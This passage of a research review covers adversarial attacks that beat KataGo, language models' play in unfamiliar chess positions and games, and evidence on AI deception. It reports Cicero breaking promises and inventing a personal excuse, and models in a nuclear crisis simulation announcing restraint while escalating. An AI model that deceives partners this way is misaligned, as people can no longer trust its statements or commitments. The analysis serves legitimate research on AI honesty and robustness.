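- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the program learns to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learns to beat the improved program.
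- **A different neural network.** A vision transformer replaces the convolutional network that KataGo used at the time.

The team then trained new attackers against the defended programs. An attacker could get the output of the program's network for any position but had no access to its weights. The table shows how often the attackers won. The 27% result comes from *Beyond the Board* and used a deeper search setting. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

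| KataGo version | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, the same attacker as in the previous row | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with further training on known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
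| After nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

Training these attackers also took fairly little computation. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much as KataGo's training, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%.

The defences worked against attacks that the program had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version typically lost only a few percent of its games to the previous attacker. But the defences didn't generalise to new variants of the attack, even though people find these about as easy to handle as the original attacks. Adding rare situations to the training data one at a time may therefore fix those situations without fixing similar ones. More search also helps, but the attackers still won many games against KataGo when it searched 1,000 times as much as it needs for superhuman play.

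Changing the network architecture didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to professional level, and the same general type of attack beat it. They suspect self-play itself is the cause, because games against opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning may never reveal that a program misjudges certain positions. KataGo's developers moved their training run to transformers in the summer of 2026. The new networks are stronger, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to attack them.

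These win rates describe the worst case. The attackers trained for a long time against a fixed program, as DORA's trained opponent did, and someone who didn't know the attack wouldn't have that advantage. But the results show that a program can play an enormous number of games, reach superhuman strength and still badly misjudge positions that an opponent can deliberately create.

These results don't show that a hybrid would do better, because none of the programs was anchored to human play. Amateurs can easily learn to recognise the danger, so human knowledge might help. But an imitation policy learns from recorded games, which will contain few examples if strong players seldom allow such positions.

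### Language models in unfamiliar positions

Researchers can use chess to test language models on positions that their training text is unlikely to cover. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The first contains positions that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions reached after ten random moves by each side, excluding any in the database. The third contains positions with pieces placed on the board at random.

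They measured the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by a strong chess engine and capped at 1,000. Illegal moves counted as 1,000.

| Model and measure | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
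| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play and searches before it moves, did far better. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three sets, and it never made an illegal move. But its highest average was about 14 times its lowest, so the sets probably differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. The illegal moves are clearer evidence of trouble with unfamiliar positions, because the rules are the same in all three sets. A harness that listed the legal moves would have prevented most of the illegal moves, but not the bad legal ones.

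Gemini and Claude used their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have since come out. Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, and it lost 12 on average in well-known positions and 299 with randomly placed pieces. Reasoning had cut the second figure by 65%, using about 17,000 tokens per position. So reasoning during play helps a great deal in unfamiliar positions, but in this test it didn't fully make up for the unfamiliarity.

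### Language models in unfamiliar games

Describing a game in a new way doesn't necessarily make it unfamiliar to a language model. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim. In one, players choose from nine numbers and try to collect three that add up to 15. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a grid where every line has that sum. Models generally played the disguised games about as well as the originals. They often identified the original game in their written reasoning, but one Gemini model played a variant of the number game almost perfectly while identifying tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning records.

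The strongest models in that study still made early mistakes in Connect Four, although its rules are well known. Search can help a lot. In a test by Aguilar Martín, a language model wrote a Connect Four simulator, and search on that simulator won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. Search on simulators also won most matches in three of the four games that Lehrach and colleagues invented.

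In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared prompted language models with self-play agents on a larger set of new games. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, of which 126 passed the team's checks. For each game, the team trained an agent by self-play for a million steps and added tree search. The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 matches per game.

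Against self-play agents, language models without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of matches, and o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%. Verma and colleagues deliberately chose a weak version of each agent, which lost to a better version 91% of the time. But the agents had practised the games, which were new to the language models. A fairer test of adapting to an unfamiliar game would give the agents no practice either. Current language models might also do much better than these older ones.

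Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, have risen quickly since GPT-5.5 scored below 1% in May 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra in September, using a standard harness that lets it keep notes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with a special test setup. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as people who are new to the games.

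Writing the rules as code gave an older model a similar boost. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it.

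Some of that gain may not come from planning, because the harness reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that memory matters too, since letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories was enough to triple its score. These improvements make it much more plausible that a prompted model could learn an unfamiliar game during play. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model can predict an opponent or an ally.

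### Average, worst-case and sampled scores

The experiments use different measures, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another, as some versions of CSRO did in rock-paper-scissors. An average score mostly reflects common situations. A worst-case score measures how well an agent does against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, as in the attacks on KataGo. Other tests sample rare positions and check the agent's move in each.

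In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) show how far an agent's results in its own games can differ from its results in sampled positions. They trained agents for Connect Four and for Chomp, in which players take turns removing blocks from a rectangle and the one who takes the poisoned corner loses. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could check every move. They also trained versions that learned from both self-play and the solver's best moves.

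| Game and training | Correct moves in its own games | Correct moves in sampled positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connect Four, self-play | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, self-play and solver | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp (10×11), self-play | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp (10×11), self-play and solver | 100% | 82.9% |

The Chomp agent that learned from the solver made no mistakes in 60 complete games, but it chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 sampled positions. The Connect Four test sampled only 56 positions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, outside knowledge improved play in both kinds of test, which is encouraging for hybrids. But a perfect solver is a much better teacher than human game records, because people make mistakes and rarely play from strange positions.

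Which rare positions are tested also matters. Kong and colleagues reached theirs through random legal moves, and Pleiss and colleagues placed some pieces in arrangements that could never occur in a real game. An opponent may never want to reach such positions, or may be unable to. The positions in the attacks on KataGo are also rare in ordinary play, but an attacker can reach them on purpose.

Random tests of a simulator have a similar limit. After 2,000 games without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that errors affect less than 0.15% of random games, but this figure doesn't measure how often a skilled opponent could trigger one. Aguilar Martín also tried searching for errors directly. In his game Beacon, the search found a fault that 2,000 random games had missed, after examining only 17 positions. In larger games, the search could take far too long.

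Researchers have measured the main approaches in different ways, so the evidence doesn't support a ranking. Diplodocus and Cicero have average scores against people, but no published worst-case test. KataGo's average play is superhuman, but its worst-case results are very poor. Most of the evidence on language models comes from games against programs and from positions or games that researchers made up.

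A direct comparison would give every agent the same rare Diplomacy positions. Duffy and colleagues' method of saving a position and replaying one phase many times would suit this. If programs played the other powers, the test could show whether each agent considers the right action and values it correctly. Testing whether an agent can predict an angry or desperate ally would require human players, and probably many of them, because each person can be surprised by a position only once.

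## Does staying close to human play make an agent cooperative and honest?

Researchers often call an agent human-compatible when it stays close to human play. The term can mean that people can predict what the agent will do, that it is a good partner, or that it is honest. An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that attacks its neighbour every spring is predictable but a poor ally, and an agent that is loyal to its ally may still lie to everyone else.

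piKL's penalty targets only predictability. It has no term for a partner's score or for the truth of a message.

Suppose France has promised England to stay out of the English Channel, and French players in the human records break such promises 30% of the time. An agent that also breaks them 30% of the time incurs no penalty. An agent that always keeps them has a KL divergence from the anchor of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, so it is penalized for being more honest than the human players.

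Search then makes a broken promise more likely whenever breaking it raises the agent's expected score. If entering the Channel raises France's expected score by 0.02, the piKL formula gives a 34% chance of entering at λ = 0.1 and 76% at λ = 0.01. Cicero uses λ = 0.003 and always takes the action with the highest total, so it would enter every time, and a gain of 0.0025 would be enough. If people broke this kind of promise only 1% of the time, Cicero would need a gain of 0.014. The anchor therefore protects a promise only to the extent that people keep promises like it. To make an agent more honest than people, a designer would have to penalise broken promises separately.

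The penalty for departing from human play can help cooperation indirectly, because an ally who follows familiar conventions is easier to support. All three experts who reviewed Diplodocus's games chose a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. However, those games didn't allow messages, so the agent had no opportunity to lie in words.

### Lies in the training data

The human records that Cicero learned from contain plenty of deceit, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe dishonesty as commonplace in Diplomacy. Their lie filter removed 5% of turns, which was a cut-off rather than an estimate of how many turns contained lies. The filter applied only to the intent model, so the language model that writes Cicero's messages still learned from nearly all of the human messages, including the lies.

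The intent labels make some of these lies harmless, because they teach the language model to promise support when Cicero plans to give it. This works only for statements about orders. A false report of what Russia said, or an invented excuse for a late reply, doesn't correspond to any order, so an intent can't make it true.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based this on intents, which tie each message to the orders Cicero plans to give that turn.

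Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute that Cicero was honest after examining its game transcripts. They also reject a claim by Mike Lewis of Meta's team that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. In their view, a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. They argue that Cicero met neither condition.

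Their strongest example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone that both would stay out of, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up.

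In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. Finally, after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

A possible defence is that Cicero meant its promises but later changed its plans. It recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. A new message can therefore make it abandon a plan that it has already described truthfully to someone else. This would make Cicero unreliable, but its original promise would not have been a lie. The defence fits some of the examples better than others:

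| Example | Could a change of plan explain it? |
|---|---|
| Demilitarised zone | Yes, because Cicero proposed the attack after the agreement |
| Agreement with Russia | Yes, because none of the quoted messages shows an earlier plan to attack |
| North Sea | Only if Cicero dropped the attack and then returned to it |
| Girlfriend | No, because the message was about the past |

Even where the defence works, saying that Cicero meant its promise slightly overstates the case, because Cicero's planner covers only the current turn and a non-aggression agreement is mostly about later ones. When Cicero made such an agreement, its planner had no plan to keep or break it, and the language model was writing what people tend to write in that position.

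Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea example, because Cicero plotted with Germany before it made its promise to England. A change of plan is still barely possible, since Cicero could have dropped the attack while talking to England and resumed it afterwards. But it is simpler to suppose that the attack remained in the plan throughout.

Cicero's design could produce such a promise without any component that plans to deceive. The promise was conditional and didn't commit Cicero to a particular order that turn, so the filter that compares messages with planned orders may have had no reason to reject it. The value filter could also have favoured it, because a message scores well if it leaves the victim of a planned attack undefended. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they will play rock. The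 filter can therefore favour messages that leave an enemy with a false belief that helps Cicero. Park and colleagues' definition of deception could cover this, but one that requires an intention to deceive might not.

The girlfriend message has a more ordinary explanation. Players in the training data often chat about their lives, and Bakhtin and colleagues found that the language model invented similar details. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but this missed some invented details. In this case, imitating people more closely made Cicero less honest.

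Meta's claim therefore holds up best for statements about Cicero's own orders in the current turn. When the team checked an early version, its messages rarely contradicted its intended action. The claim that Cicero would never "intentionally" backstab an ally is much harder to defend, even with that qualifier. But Park and colleagues chose striking examples from 40 games in which Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Those examples don't show how often it deceived people or whether it did so more than a human player would.

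### Comparing messages with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human playing time. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the orders they planned to give. They then marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie.

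A language model trained on Diplomacy messages extracted the moves that players discussed. Let *m* be one of these moves, *I* a player's planned orders before the negotiation and *F* the player's final orders. If a player promises *m* but *m* is not in *F*, the player has broken a commitment. If someone else suggests *m*, the suggestion counts as successful persuasion when

$$m \notin I \quad \text{and} \quad m \in F$$

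For example, suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea and England suggests moving to Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
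| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but the two broke almost the same number of commitments per game, about 1.4 for each person and 1.3 for each Cicero. People broke more commitments per message largely because they sent fewer messages, about 107 per game compared with about 205 for each Cicero.

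The detection method is also unreliable. When the team compared it with expert judgements, only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were genuine, and it found 71% of those the experts identified. It looks only for specific moves and checks back no further than the previous message, so it can't detect the betrayal of a general alliance. It would probably have missed much of what Park and colleagues complain about.

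A broken commitment is not necessarily a lie. Experts judged 16 of 1,611 sampled messages from human players to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. One person playing France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true and then moved there. The defence of Cicero, that it changed its plans after making a promise, may therefore apply to human players too.

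People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, only five were lies, so these suspicions are poor evidence about honesty. People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. Players knew that bots were taking part and could identify them fairly well by the end, which may have made them more suspicious of Cicero and more willing to deceive it.

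A survey of the players suggests that Cicero was not an especially good partner. Of 42 responses, 52% disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for making plans with other players. Only 17% agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, while 45% agreed that people did.

### Winning through tactics

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Chance alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. Cicero also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, with a lead that ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

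People, however, were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore conclude that Cicero relies more on strategy than on communication. They also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three players could send messages and four could not. In some games, they replaced the messages with random ones from old games. Compared with random messages, the most helpful type of message gained a player only 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

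This is good evidence that Cicero's tactics mattered more than its persuasion. It doesn't show that Cicero's messages were useless with people, because Cicero never played people without being able to send messages. Its low success rate may also be partly due to people's reluctance to take advice from a player they believed was a bot.

Cicero's tactical knowledge can also help detect deceit. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value function to estimate the results of actions the players might take and identify offers that are "too good to be true". An agent could perhaps run a similar check on its own promises and avoid any it would soon have a strong reason to break.

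### Human-like messages

Making a language model sound more like a person raises the same problem. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares people and models on eight tactics, including apologies, compliments, reassurance and sharing information. The three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, poorly matched people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts, and fine-tuning on human messages did not eliminate these differences.

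None of this measures honesty. The comparison records whether a message contains reassurance, but not whether the sender then attacked, so a model could match people on all eight tactics while lying constantly.

The choice of training messages might even encourage lying. The researchers used 18,420 messages from turns in which the sender gained centres, because they wanted examples of effective negotiation. This selection would include messages from a player who reassured a neighbour and then took one of the neighbour's centres. The paper doesn't report how many of the messages came before a betrayal, so the size of any effect is unknown.

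### When models choose what to signal

Cicero's sincerity is hard to judge because its plans can change between making a promise and submitting its orders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, avoids this problem with a simulated nuclear crisis. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next action, and then chooses a public signal and a private action together, so a later change of plan can't explain a mismatch between them.

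GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival powers, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50% for Gemini.

Claude's overall rate doesn't show how its behavior changed as the stakes rose. At low levels of conflict, its signals matched its actions 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. In a passage that Payne (2026) quotes in *Shall we play a game?*, Claude predicted that its opponent would expect restraint and wrote that its escalation "exploits that miscalculation". If the written reasoning reflects how Claude made the decision, this was planned deception.

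Signals that match actions don't guarantee honesty, though. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the next. It signalled 725 on the simulation's escalation scale and chose 725, but a random accident built into the simulation raised the action to 1,000, or full nuclear war. Payne argues that the attack exploited the earlier reputation, but a measure that compares signals with chosen actions one turn at a time would count this turn as honest. A mismatch can also mean that a player did less harm than it threatened, as on the turn before the attack, when GPT-5.2 signalled 350 and chose 80.

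These rates come from a few games between models that newer ones have since replaced. The simulation also encourages bluffing because models give their signal and their action separately. In Patel's Clocktower games, the evil team has to lie to win. A model that deceives in such games may be following the rules well and might behave differently where people expect honesty.

Behaviour also varies between games. When the media company Every launched its AI Diplomacy project in 2025, it described Claude as often choosing peace over victory, and o3 as scheming and manipulating other models. In Payne's crisis games without a deadline, Claude won every match against the other models through steady escalation. The two projects may have used different versions of Claude, but a peaceful record in one game is weak evidence of peaceful behaviour in another.

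*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, uses a design better suited to the dispute over Cicero. Three leading models play six repeated games in which they state a private intention, make a public announcement, and then act. The records show whether a model already planned to break its word when it made the announcement. The equivalent test for Cicero would compare each message with the orders Cicero intended when it sent the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded those intended orders but used them to measure persuasion, and they judged Cicero's promises by its final orders.
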